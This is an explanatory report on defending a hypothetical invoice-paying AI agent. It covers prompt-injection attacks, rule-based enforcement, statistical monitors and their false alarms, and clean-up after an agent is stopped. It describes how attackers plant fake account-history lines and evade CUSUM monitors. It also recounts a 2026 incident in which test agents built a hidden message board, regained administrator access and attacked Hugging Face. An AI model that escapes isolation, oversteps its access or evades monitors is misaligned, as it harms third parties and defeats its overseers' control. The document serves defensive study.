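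The same paper describes a collection of 153 records of attack chains that the researchers carried out. This number doesn't measure how many attacks AGATE stops. Runs without AGATE suggest why rules on sequences are needed. The agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs when the wording made the malicious purpose apparent, and in 23 of 52 when routine wording concealed the same kind of structure. The two groups used different scenarios and methods of judging, so the comparison is rough.

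Kekatos and colleagues looked for the source of a value in the record of earlier calls. They applied formal rules to runs that other researchers had recorded, and ran no agents themselves. These runs included some from AgentDojo and some from STAC, a set of 483 attack chains whose calls look harmless individually.

Their first rules required an approval before any risky type of action, such as a payment or a deletion:

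| Recorded runs | Share in which a rule raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 29.3% |

Most companies would not accept a rule that stops three in ten harmless runs, and in AgentDojo's banking tasks the share was 79.2 percent. The rates are this high because the recorded runs hardly ever contain approvals. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction and has no later turn to approve anything, so a rule that requires approval raises an alarm at every payment. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks whose policy requires confirmation, the user gives permission before the agent changes something in 52.5 percent of the recorded runs. The high rate of false alarms is therefore due more to the test sets than to this type of rule.

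A second rule used the history properly by flagging a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. In the banking tasks, false alarms fell from 44.0 percent, the rate for a rule that flags every financial action, to 24.0 percent, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent.

However, attackers can write to that history. The researchers added one line to the material the agent reads, formatted like an entry in the account data and naming the attacker's account. The rule then treated the attacker as a known recipient in 94 percent of the runs it had previously flagged. When the researchers changed the rule to trust a value only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made, none of the planted lines worked, and neither detection nor false alarms changed.

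The enforcement point for the invoice agent should therefore take account numbers only from the register's own replies. Like the payee rule, this depends on a sound register. Both versions of the rule gave the same results on the original runs, so a test without attackers would not have revealed the difference between them.

### Typed tools and a general shell

In the examples so far, each call shows what it does. A typed tool such as `pay(supplier, account, amount)` has a fixed effect, and its arguments contain the facts a rule needs. But many agents also have a shell, a tool that runs any command on a computer. If the agent proposes `python settle.py`, a monitor that receives only the command text can't determine which files the script will read or which websites it will contact. Tiffany and colleagues blocked a general Python tool in their Toolathlon tests for this reason.

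Tether gets around the problem by observing what a command does before its effects become final:

1. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the computer's file system, so changes don't reach the real files.
2. It records the program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, and holds network requests at a gateway.
3. It translates these records into a few basic actions, such as "copy" and "upload", and works out the new labels.
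4. If the policy permits all the actions, it makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

The records don't show what a program does with data in its own memory, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that the content of the first went into the second. Tether makes the same cautious assumption about a model's context, but here it applies only to what one process and its descendants have read, rather than to everything the agent has read.

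Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding and administration agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. They also tested the Auto Mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a language model judges each command. In its default setting, Auto Mode caught 91.6 percent of the attacks and stopped 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, as one would expect of a monitor that judges the command line.

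Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace every action. The researchers excluded runs with background processes, databases or harm that lay only in what the content meant, such as malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. They had also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so it may work better on these tests than on new tasks. Some false alarms are hard to avoid. For example, a command that searches every file for a word also opens secret files, so Tether treats the agent as having read them.

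Tether can decrypt secure web traffic only for the simulated services in the tests, so with a real bank it would have the same blind spot as AEGIS. It also has no rules yet on the number or rate of actions, such as payments. A company that wants to control payments is better off giving its agents a typed payment tool and no shell. For agents that need a shell, such as coding agents, Tether gives much more information than the command text does.

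### Fixed plans and room to adapt

All of these rules restrict an agent that still chooses its next step after reading untrusted material. A stricter design settles the steps beforehand. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed one called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025. It separates control, meaning which steps happen in which order, from the data that passes through them. For the invoice agent, the plan might be:

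1. Read the email and extract the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount.
2. Fetch the supplier's account from the register.
3. Check that the invoice is open.
4. Pay the amount to that account.

The system fixes this plan before it reads the email. The plan has no step that changes bank details, and an instruction in the email can't add one, however persuasive it is. No method of detecting injections can guarantee this. The email can still supply a false amount, so the plan also needs rules on data. CaMeL includes some rules on where data may go.

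A fixed plan makes the agent less flexible. If the invoice turns out to be in dollars and the plan has no step for exchange rates, the agent can't add one. According to Tiffany and colleagues, CaMeL's policies are fixed graphs of steps that carry out the task themselves, and they support only tasks that a user sets in a single turn.

Later systems give agents somewhat more freedom. Sapien's policies allow many different sequences, and they can contain a gap that Sapien fills during the run. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a to-do list, the first policy permits only fetching the list. Sapien then writes rules for the tasks on the list. In one AgentDojo task of this kind, a fixed list of allowed tools excluded email as too risky, and the agent failed because the to-do list included sending a reply. Sapien allowed an email, but only to the person who had sent the list.

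Filling a gap lets text from outside the request influence the rules. Tiffany and colleagues consider this legitimate when the user has named the source, since she has in effect made it part of her request. But anyone who can edit that source can then give the agent orders. In their security tests, the researchers treated a gap filled from material the attacker controls as permission for everything. A manager who tells the invoice agent to "do what the supplier's email asks" creates this kind of gap.

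In Progent, a model can revise the rules after any tool result, whereas FORGE uses only rules that people fixed before the run. Palumbo and colleagues give up automatic adaptation to new tasks because nobody can yet guarantee that rules written by a model match what the user wants.

Even a policy that leaves an agent some freedom can block legitimate work if it is based on wrong assumptions. One Sapien policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", based on the user's request, but the database listed "London Luxury". On the long Toolathlon tasks, agents resolved 84 percent of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 31 percent of refusals were followed by an allowed call. Most refusals there blocked the main action of the task, such as changing a payment, so the agent had no other way to complete the task.

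Most invoices need the same four steps, so the company could fix the sequence that leads to a payment and let the invoice agent choose freely among tools that only read internal records. An invoice in dollars would then go to the clerk instead of through the fixed sequence, along with the exchange rate the agent has looked up.

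## Telling adaptation from compromise

An invoice agent that chooses freely among read-only tools can behave in new ways without breaking any rule. Suppose the company's instances normally use 5 percent of their calls to look up suppliers' bank details, and one morning some of them use 10 percent. Each lookup is allowed, but an attacker might be collecting account numbers.

The rise is an example of drift, a change in an agent's behaviour away from what the company observed or approved earlier, whatever the cause. Ordinary variation doesn't count as drift, so the company first has to know how much variation is ordinary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) argues that attempts to stabilise a model's output also need a measured baseline, because without one nobody can tell whether an apparent improvement is more than noise.

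### Four causes of the same pattern

The extra lookups could have at least four causes:

- A new kind of task. The company has bought another firm, and the agent has to check the accounts of all its suppliers.
- A model update. The new version looks up the account a second time before it pays.
- A degraded run. The agent has lost track of its earlier results and repeats the same lookups.
- Steering by someone else. An email contains an instruction to collect bank details.

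Degradation can come from the program around the model. When a context grows too long, the program may replace older parts with a summary that leaves out a rule. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) cites two papers from 2026 on constraints that agents lose this way. How soon agents degrade is less certain. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, but that figure comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions.

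A log of tool calls may look the same in all four cases, so the company needs other evidence:

| Cause | Evidence for it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of task | New types of request arrived before the change | An attacker can send a new type of request |
| Model update | All instances change at once, and the model behaves differently in standard tests | Instances that share a poisoned source also change together |
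| Degraded run | The change grows with the length of the run and disappears in a fresh instance | An agent that reads a malicious email late in its run shows the same pattern |
| Steering | The change follows a particular email and disappears when the company replays the run without it | A genuine email about a new task has the same effect |

Repeating a task also helps tell adaptation from compromise. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that overstep their authority in tasks with several tool calls. When a task led to overstepping at least once, it did so again in about 83 to 86 percent of repeated runs on average. If an agent keeps overstepping when it has read nothing from outsiders, the cause is probably its model or its task.

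The replay is the best of these tests for finding which text changed the agent's behaviour, but it can't establish whether the change was legitimate. A genuine request and a malicious email both enter the context as text and both affect the next call. They differ in whether the sender had the right to ask for that call, which can't be determined from counts of tool calls. The company can use statistics to detect a change, but it needs the text's provenance and the user's request to judge whether the change was legitimate.

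### Wald's test on the invoice agent

A behavioural baseline is a record of what a build normally does. *TraceAegis* (2025) derives one from the order of agents' tool calls and whether those calls make sense together. The simplest baseline for the invoice agent is its share of bank lookups, which is normally 5 percent. Suppose compromise raises that share to 10 percent.

Abraham Wald devised a test in the 1940s that re-evaluates the evidence after every observation. The company keeps a score that starts at zero and adds the logarithm of how much likelier the latest call is under compromise:

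change after a lookup = ln(0.10 / 0.05) = +0.693

change after any other call = ln(0.90 / 0.95) = −0.054

For error rates of 1 percent in both directions, the limits are ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.595 and −4.595. The company treats the agent as compromised if the score reaches the upper limit, treats it as healthy if the score reaches the lower one, and keeps counting while the score is between them.

A compromised agent's score rises by 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054, or about 0.0207 per call. Since 1 percent of compromised agents end at the wrong limit, the average final score is 0.98 × 4.595, or 4.50. A verdict on a compromised agent therefore takes about 4.50 / 0.0207, or 218 calls on average, which is nearly all of the agent's 240-call life. Clearing a healthy agent takes about 270 calls on average, so many runs would end without a verdict.

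No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's test, according to a theorem cited in *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies the test to agents before their release. The theorem assumes that the calls are independent and that the two rates are known.

Detection is faster when the monitored event is much more common under compromise than in normal operation. In *SweepSketch* (2026), a system that detects attacks on computer networks, the suspicious event occurs in 3.45 percent of normal packets and 90 percent of attack packets, so the alarm can go off at the second packet. If the invoice agent changes bank details in 0.5 percent of its calls normally and 10 percent under compromise, Wald's formula gives about 22 calls to detect the compromise, or just over a minute.

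The company could also set a trap by adding a fake supplier record to the register that no legitimate task needs. A single attempt to pay that supplier would be strong evidence of compromise. *AgentShield* (2026) uses a similar kind of deception and tests for false alarms in 485 runs without an attack. Even if none of those runs produced a false alarm, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8 percent. The trap would also miss an attacker who names his own account in an email, because that attack doesn't involve the fake record.

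### CUSUM and changes in the middle of a run

Wald's test assumes that an agent is either healthy or compromised throughout its run. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) distinguishes this from change detection, where the behaviour switches at an unknown moment. A malicious email in the fourth minute causes such a switch. By then the invoice agent has made 80 harmless calls, and its score has fallen to about −1.3 on average. Just bringing the score back to zero would take about 65 more calls.

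The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, removes this credit for past good behaviour by never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + change)

The company raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. With the threshold at 4.595, seven bank lookups in a row would trigger it, but lookups scattered among other calls would take much longer. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM for another purpose, notes that the threshold balances detection speed against false alarms.

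An attacker can also easily evade CUSUM by raising the lookup share less than the company expected. At a share of 7 percent, the score still falls slightly on average, because its changes of +0.693 and −0.054 are designed to detect a share of 10 percent. *Many Steps into One* (2026) discusses this situation and cites earlier work in which detection can take longer than the usual wait for a false alarm. The attacker would get about five extra lookups per run and may need only one.

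### Pooling evidence across instances

Since one run contains little evidence, the company could combine the calls of several instances of the same build. If a model update raises the share of lookups to 10 percent in ten simultaneous instances, they together produce 218 calls in just over a minute.

Pooling is much worse at finding one hijacked instance among ten. The overall share rises only from 5 to 5.5 percent, and Wald's test would need about 17,600 calls to detect the difference. Ten instances together make 2,400 calls in their lifetimes, so the hijacked one would have ended long before the test detected it.

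A pooled baseline can also hide differences between healthy groups. If instances that handle domestic invoices look up bank details in 2 percent of their calls, and instances that handle foreign invoices do so in 8 percent, the pooled average may well be 5 percent. A hijacked domestic instance with a rate of 6 percent then looks almost normal, although that is three times the usual rate for its group.

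The alternative is to score each instance separately and act on the highest score. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) treats the maximum and the average as two ways of handling uncertainty about which agents are affected. For the company, averages are suited to detecting updates and other shared changes, while separate scores are suited to detecting injections. But the more instances the company scores separately, the more will exceed the threshold by chance.

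### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and attackers compromise 10 of them. A detector catches 95 percent of compromised runs and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of healthy ones:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 10 | 9.5 |
| Healthy | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.4 |

Only 9.5 of 109.4 alarms, or about 9 percent, are real. An alarm raises the probability of compromise from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent, but a clerk who investigates ten alarms will usually find nothing in at least nine of them.

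The result is worse if the 1 percent false-alarm rate applies to each call rather than each run. Even 0.1 percent per call would be too high, because independent false alarms at that rate would affect about 21 percent of 240-call runs, or more than 2,100 healthy runs a day. To keep the rate at 1 percent per run, the company would need a rate of about 0.004 percent per call.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so they affect slightly fewer harmless episodes than independent errors would. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) reports a test of a detector that flagged about 5 percent of harmless calls, in episodes with a median of 23 scored calls. If the errors had been independent, about 69 percent of harmless episodes would have contained at least one flag, but 59 percent did.

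### How detectors perform in tests

Published test scores often hide this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports that a fast detector found 86 to 92 percent of the anomalies in external data, but Abbasi and colleagues point out that those data contained no harmless runs, so the result gives no false-alarm rate.

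Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, gives both rates. He trained classifiers on recorded sessions from two collections. Abbasi and colleagues tested simple trained detectors, as well as AlignmentCheck, a released monitor in which a language model compares each action with the user's request. The last column below applies their rates to the company's 10 compromised runs in 10,000:

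| Detector and test data | Compromised runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak's best classifier, RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 1.3% |
| The same type of classifier, ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% | 0.2% |
| Abbasi and colleagues' classifier of tool use and behaviour, synthetic runs | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.5% |
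| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, synthetic runs | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.3% |

The synthetic runs included harmless ones that resembled attacks, which partly explains the high false-alarm rates. The number of alarms a company gets will depend on its own mix of easy and confusing runs.

Zavrak's classifiers needed the content of the calls. A detector that used only tool names, the length of replies and a hash of the arguments ranked an attacked session above a harmless one 64 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. With content, the same method reached about 92 percent. Even then, it caught 87 percent of attacks that changed both a tool's input and output, but only 37 percent of those that changed the input alone, which may be the only difference between a payment to the wrong account and a correct one.

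New tools were the most direct cause of false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues simulated new tools by hiding all tool names from the detectors, which raised one detector's false-alarm rate from 19 to 66 percent and another's from 4.5 to 74 percent. Both detectors were in effect flagging adaptation as compromise. Randomly hiding some tool names during training kept the second detector's rate between about 5 and 7 percent.

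Detectors trained on one collection of runs also failed on another. Every detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on the synthetic runs did no better than chance on AgentDojo, although one of the same methods was nearly perfect when trained on AgentDojo itself. Such detectors may have learned how researchers generated the data rather than how hijacked agents behave. Some relied on a surface feature that an attacker controls, and changing it reduced the share of attacks one detector caught from 77 to 3 percent.

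*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found a similar weakness in detectors that scan text for injections. Format alone changed how often they flagged harmless text. The paper calls its detection rates upper bounds because the attacks came from fixed templates.

### ProbGuard and the prediction of unsafe states

A monitor could also ignore the cause of a change and estimate where the run is heading. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, do this with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. For the invoice agent, it would work as follows:

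1. An expert describes each moment of a run by a few true-or-false facts, such as "bank details changed" and "change confirmed". Each combination is a state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones.
2. The company records earlier runs and counts how often each state follows another.
3. During a new run, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay out of the unsafe states. If it falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes.

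Rare transitions may be missing from the records, so ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible transition. Suppose earlier agents reached the state "changed but not confirmed" 200 times and then either paid, asked the clerk or stopped. If 30 of them paid, the estimated risk is (30 + 1) / (200 + 3), or about 15 percent. If the other two outcomes are safe, the probability of staying safe is 85 percent. ProbGuard would intervene with a threshold of 90 percent but not with one of 70 percent.

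In a driving simulator, ProbGuard's false-alarm rate depended heavily on its threshold. With a threshold of 30 percent, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, though only a hundredth of a second ahead in one scenario. The false-alarm rate was 75 percent with a threshold of 50 percent and 100 percent with a threshold of 70 percent.

Wang and colleagues also tested simulated household robots that GPT-4o mini controlled. The monitor either stopped the task or added a warning to the model's prompt:

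| Response | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warning preserved much more useful work than stopping did at the same threshold. But a warning only works if the model responds sensibly, which is a poor assumption if an attacker is steering it.

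Each chain came from only 30 recorded runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee for the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Using the model also means assuming that the chosen facts capture everything relevant from the past. An agent that has read a malicious email and one that hasn't may share a state but go on to behave very differently, and the experiments didn't test prompt injection.

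### Intent-based access

Intent-based access makes a permission depend on the purpose of an action. For example, an agent may pay invoice 903 if the manager asked it to, but not if she only asked it to check the invoice. This addresses the difference in authority between adaptation and steering, and it lets an agent use an unforeseen tool when the task calls for it.

Telling adaptation from compromise requires judging whether an action serves the user's purpose. AlignmentCheck leaves this to a language model, whose task is to flag any step that serves another aim. The results are the best argument for this approach. With either of the two language models tested, AlignmentCheck ranked a hijacked AgentDojo run above a harmless one about 93 percent of the time, without any training on these data. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 6.3 percent of the runs in which an attack had failed, so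 it mostly responded to what agents did rather than to the presence of malicious text. However, the results may be too favourable, because Meta, which developed AlignmentCheck, had already evaluated it on AgentDojo.

Even if attackers hijacked 2 percent of runs, most of the same monitor's alarms would still be false. Abbasi and colleagues estimate that 32 percent of its alarms would be real on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 5.4 percent on the synthetic runs. A permission system that blocked every action the monitor flagged would therefore block a lot of legitimate work.

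Intent checks also miss attacks that fit the request. If the manager wants an invoice paid and the agent pays it to an attacker's account, the action appears to serve her goal. AlignmentCheck doesn't read tool results, which keeps injected text away from the judge but also prevents the judge from comparing the account with the supplier's record. A fixed rule on payees handles this case better. Intent checks are more useful for actions that no rule covers, and they should only be able to narrow what the rules allow.

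### Trust scores

A trust score combines several pieces of evidence into one number, and access depends on that number. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI's sample rule for payments requires a risk score below 70. The case for such scores is that weak evidence can add up. After one alarm from the detector with 95 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms, the probability of compromise is 9 percent. A second alarm from an equally good detector with independent errors raises it to 90 percent.

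That argument depends mostly on the second source being independent. Raghav's detector reads a model's internal activity just before it writes its output, and predicts whether an agent under pressure from another agent will reveal a secret. He set it to halt about one in twenty harmless episodes. Alone it caught 10 of 38 leaks, and the best combination with a second detector that read the same input caught 9. To be useful, a second source must have different information, as the supplier register or a person who knows the supplier would.

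Scores are also easy to manipulate. Ramil and colleagues describe an attacker who registers a valid agent, builds up a good reputation and then secretly swaps the model. For an agent that runs for 12 minutes, the reputation has to belong to the build or the owner, so a hijacked instance starts with the reputation built up over thousands of healthy runs. Slow attacks may never lower the score. Chu warns that a document can corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point, and found no benchmark that tests such attacks.

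A score of 70 has no meaning until someone has compared it with outcomes. If the company interprets it as a 70 percent risk, about seven in ten runs with that score should turn out to be compromised. With ten compromised runs a day, some of them undetected, collecting enough cases to check this would take a long time. Until then, the company should use scores to decide which runs to examine more closely, and never to grant a right that the rules would otherwise withhold.

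### Graded responses

If 9 percent of alarms are real, an alarm doesn't justify ending a run, but it does justify a cheap precaution. Suppose a compromised agent would send a 5,000-euro payment to an attacker. After an alarm, the expected loss is about 434 euros, so a 10-euro check by a clerk is worthwhile. Without an alarm, the expected loss is about 0.25 euros, so the same check costs far more than it saves.

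For the same reason, Raghav recommends two thresholds, a lenient one that sends individual calls to a reviewer and a strict one that halts the agent. In his main test, the lenient setting caught 31 of 38 leaks and flagged 5.5 percent of the calls in episodes where the agent never gave in. The strict setting caught far fewer leaks but rarely interrupted harmless work. The strict threshold must be set on data not used in training. When Raghav set it on the training episodes, it halted 29 percent of harmless episodes instead of about 5 percent.

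The company could first reduce the invoice agent's rights. The agent keeps reading orders and preparing payments, but no payment goes out until a clerk approves it. If she finds an unexplained account number, the company ends the run and withdraws the agent's credentials. If she finds a new kind of invoice, she releases the payments, and someone reviews whether the baseline should change. An enforcement point has to apply the reduced rights, because a steered agent may ignore a request to be careful.

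Reviewing alarms also takes time. At five minutes each, 109 alarms a day take about nine hours, and 2,100 would take about 175. An attacker could also send odd but harmless invoices to trigger alarms, to delay payments or exhaust the reviewers before the real attack. The company therefore has to base the lenient threshold on how many cases its clerks can examine properly, and rely on fixed rules for payments that nobody reviews.

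## What remains after an agent ends

A clerk who finds an unexplained account number can end the invoice agent's run, but this doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The same is true when a run ends normally after 12 minutes. A supplier's record may now contain a different bank account, a payment may be scheduled for Friday, and a helper may still be looking up orders.

### Six things that can outlast a run

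Suppose the agent reads an email with injected instructions in its fourth minute, and the company stops it in the ninth. Six kinds of things may remain:

| What remains | Example | What the shutdown has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed records | A new bank account for supplier 4711 | Restore the old account and check every payment made since the change |
| Running jobs | Three payments scheduled for Friday | Cancel them, or give them to the clerk for a new decision |
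| Issued credentials | The agent's certificate and its token for the payment service | Refuse renewal and revoke whatever hasn't expired |
| Helper agents | Two helpers that are checking purchase orders | Stop them, withdraw their credentials and clean up after each of them |
| Shared memory | A note that the supplier has changed banks | Hide the note from later instances until the clerk has checked it |
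| Messages to other agents | A promise to a supplier's agent to pay early | Send a correction and name a person to handle the reply |

The company has to withdraw the credentials before anyone cancels the three payments, because a helper that still has a valid token could schedule them again. A helper's token is separate from the agent's and can outlast it, so the authorization server should never give the helper's token a later expiry time than the agent's.

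The clean-up program should restore the old account only if the register still contains the value that the agent wrote. If the clerk has since phoned the supplier and entered the correct account, an unconditional restore would overwrite her correction. Restoring the record also doesn't recover any money that other instances paid to the false account in the meantime.

The note in shared memory is easy to overlook because it has no effect until another instance reads it. At 40 runs per working day, one false note could mislead 40 agents by the next evening. Attackers may not need access to the memory store to plant one. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that plants entries through ordinary queries to the agent, with a reported injection success rate of 98.2 percent. For the attack to work, a later instance must also act on the entry, and Chu also cites work in which planted entries redirected agents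 across tasks.

The agent can't be responsible for its own clean-up, because it may crash or follow an attacker's instructions. A separate program has to do it, using an inventory of everything the agent creates that could outlast it. Each tool can add an entry before it acts, with the agent instance's identifier and the name of a person who will own the result. An expiry date on jobs and credentials limits the damage if the inventory misses one.

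### Approved actions with unapproved results

An inventory of tool calls can still miss changes that the agent never requested. Many databases contain triggers, stored rules that make a further change whenever a certain change occurs. If the agent marks an invoice as paid, a trigger might create a notification telling the supplier to expect the money. An enforcement point that approved the agent's call would have no information about the notification.

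Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe a system called EffectMatch that checks the result as well as the call. It compares two collections of changes, the approved outcome *A* and the actual outcome *E*:

*A* = {invoice: pending → paid}

*E* = {invoice: pending → paid; new notification}

Repeated changes count separately, so two identical notifications are not the same as one. If EffectMatch can establish that its record of *E* is complete, the result is "exact" when *E* = *A* and "diverged" when they differ. If it can't establish this, the result is "indeterminate".

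With a database that can hold changes back, the check proceeds as follows:

1. The company's application specifies the permitted changes, based on the request, the current data and its business rules. This approval covers one execution only.
2. EffectMatch checks every route through which the operation could make a lasting change. It must be able to observe or block each one, and it refuses to start if it finds a route it can't classify.
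3. It runs the command in a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo.
4. It collects all the changes, including those made by triggers, and compares them with the approval.
5. If they match, it makes them permanent. If not, it undoes them all.
6. It saves the decision, so that later steps can go ahead only after an exact result.

The agent must not supply either the approval or the record of its changes that is compared with it, because the agent would then be vouching for itself.

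The largest test used 206 simulated tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, with three runs per task in each condition. The researchers replayed recorded tool calls, sometimes leaving out a change or making it twice. They compared EffectMatch with running the calls directly and with a simpler safeguard that discarded the result whenever a tool reported an error:

| | Direct execution | Discard after a tool error | EffectMatch |
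|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results saved, no fault | 618 of 618 | 597 of 618 | 618 of 618 |
| Wrong results saved, change left out | 354 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |
| Wrong results saved, change made twice | 138 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |

The simpler safeguard rejected 21 correct results because the agent had run into an error and recovered. EffectMatch accepted them because it checks the final state.

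The zeros come from a test that was easier than ordinary use. For these 206 tasks, *A* was the saved result of an earlier clean run, so EffectMatch already had the right answer and only had to detect differences from it. In ordinary use, someone has to work out the right answer beforehand, which the researchers did independently for only 15 tasks. On those tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 144 wrong results, 27 of which were in databases. A rule that examined only the database commands accepted all 27, because triggers caused the faults and the commands themselves hadn't changed.

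The researchers also introduced every fault themselves. They ran live agents 108 times across six tasks, half of the time with EffectMatch, but every run produced the approved result. These runs suggest that EffectMatch can work with real agents, but they don't show how often it would catch their mistakes. EffectMatch initially saved only 51 of 54 correct results, and the other three needed a software repair and a new run.

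In one experiment on programs that end too early, the process stopped in 90 executions after saving a correct result but before saving the decision. New processes found no decision and blocked all further steps. That is the safe choice, but it left someone to sort out 90 correct results.

EffectMatch can't stop a payment an outside bank has already made. It can compare the bank's records with the approval afterwards and block later steps, but Zhang and colleagues treat any repair as a new action that needs its own approval. An exact match also doesn't show that the approval was correct, because the approval, like the payee rule, is only as reliable as the supplier register.

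### A message board that outlived its agents

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It intended each agent to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They investigated for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and had access to OpenAI's records. OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation but could remove non-public information from the report.

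The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week through an internal service that supplied software packages. Each agent had its own isolated environment, but many could reach this service. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already built a message board there in May without exploiting any vulnerability. They used a shared credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages.

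The board let agents build on the work of others that had already finished and, in the words of OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), "pick up where others left off". On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access. Ending the earlier agents had not prevented this, because any agent that found the material could restore the access.

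Deleting the messages didn't solve the problem either. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which happened to wipe the board, but agents had a new one by 8 July. The research model behind most of the attack had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, and thinks this probably made the idea of a board more obvious to the model. A habit learned in training is part of the build, so every new instance starts with it.

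Responders had to clean up much the same things as those on the list for the invoice agent. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six workloads that agents had started, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI later stopped all use of the research model. By 23 July, staff reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but they found another version still in light use and stopped it on 29 July.

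These agents were working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, and some of the tasks may have been impossible, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often invoice agents would attack anyone. The lesson about isolation applies more widely, because it depends on what the agents shared. Two invoice agents on separate machines can still communicate through any field that one can write to and the other can read, such as the comments on a supplier's record. The company needs a list of these fields and should treat text from another instance as untrusted input.

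### Weeks between an action and its discovery

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service, and took it offline |
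| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

Nine days passed between the start of the break-in and the discovery of who was responsible. In that time, the invoice agent could complete 1,080 runs back to back. The alert on 27 June worked and responders identified the message board, so better sensors alone would not have prevented the delay. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response in early July did not know that the board existed or recognize the significance of the agents' communication.

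OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. The company estimates in hindsight that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The two periods total an hour, enough time for five runs of the invoice agent.

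In another case, which took longer to discover, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal in June 2026, and the company learned of it only in August. Reading a file normally doesn't change it, so comparing final states, as EffectMatch does, would not reveal the access. Evidence of such an action has to come from a record made at the time.

### The minimum audit record

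Kasselman and colleagues require organisations to keep durable logs from which they can reconstruct an agent's behaviour and authority afterwards. Their draft lists seven items as a minimum. For one payment, the invoice agent's log might contain:

| Required item | Example |
|---|---|
| Authenticated identifier of the agent | payables/invoice-agent/7f3a |
| User or system it acts for, if any | The manager |
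| Resource or tool | Payment service |
| Requested action and the decision | Pay 1,840 euros for invoice 903, allowed |
| Time and a number linking related requests | 10:06:14, request 58213 |
| Assessed condition or risk that influenced the decision | Approved build, low risk |
| Any revocation or other remedy, and its cause | None |

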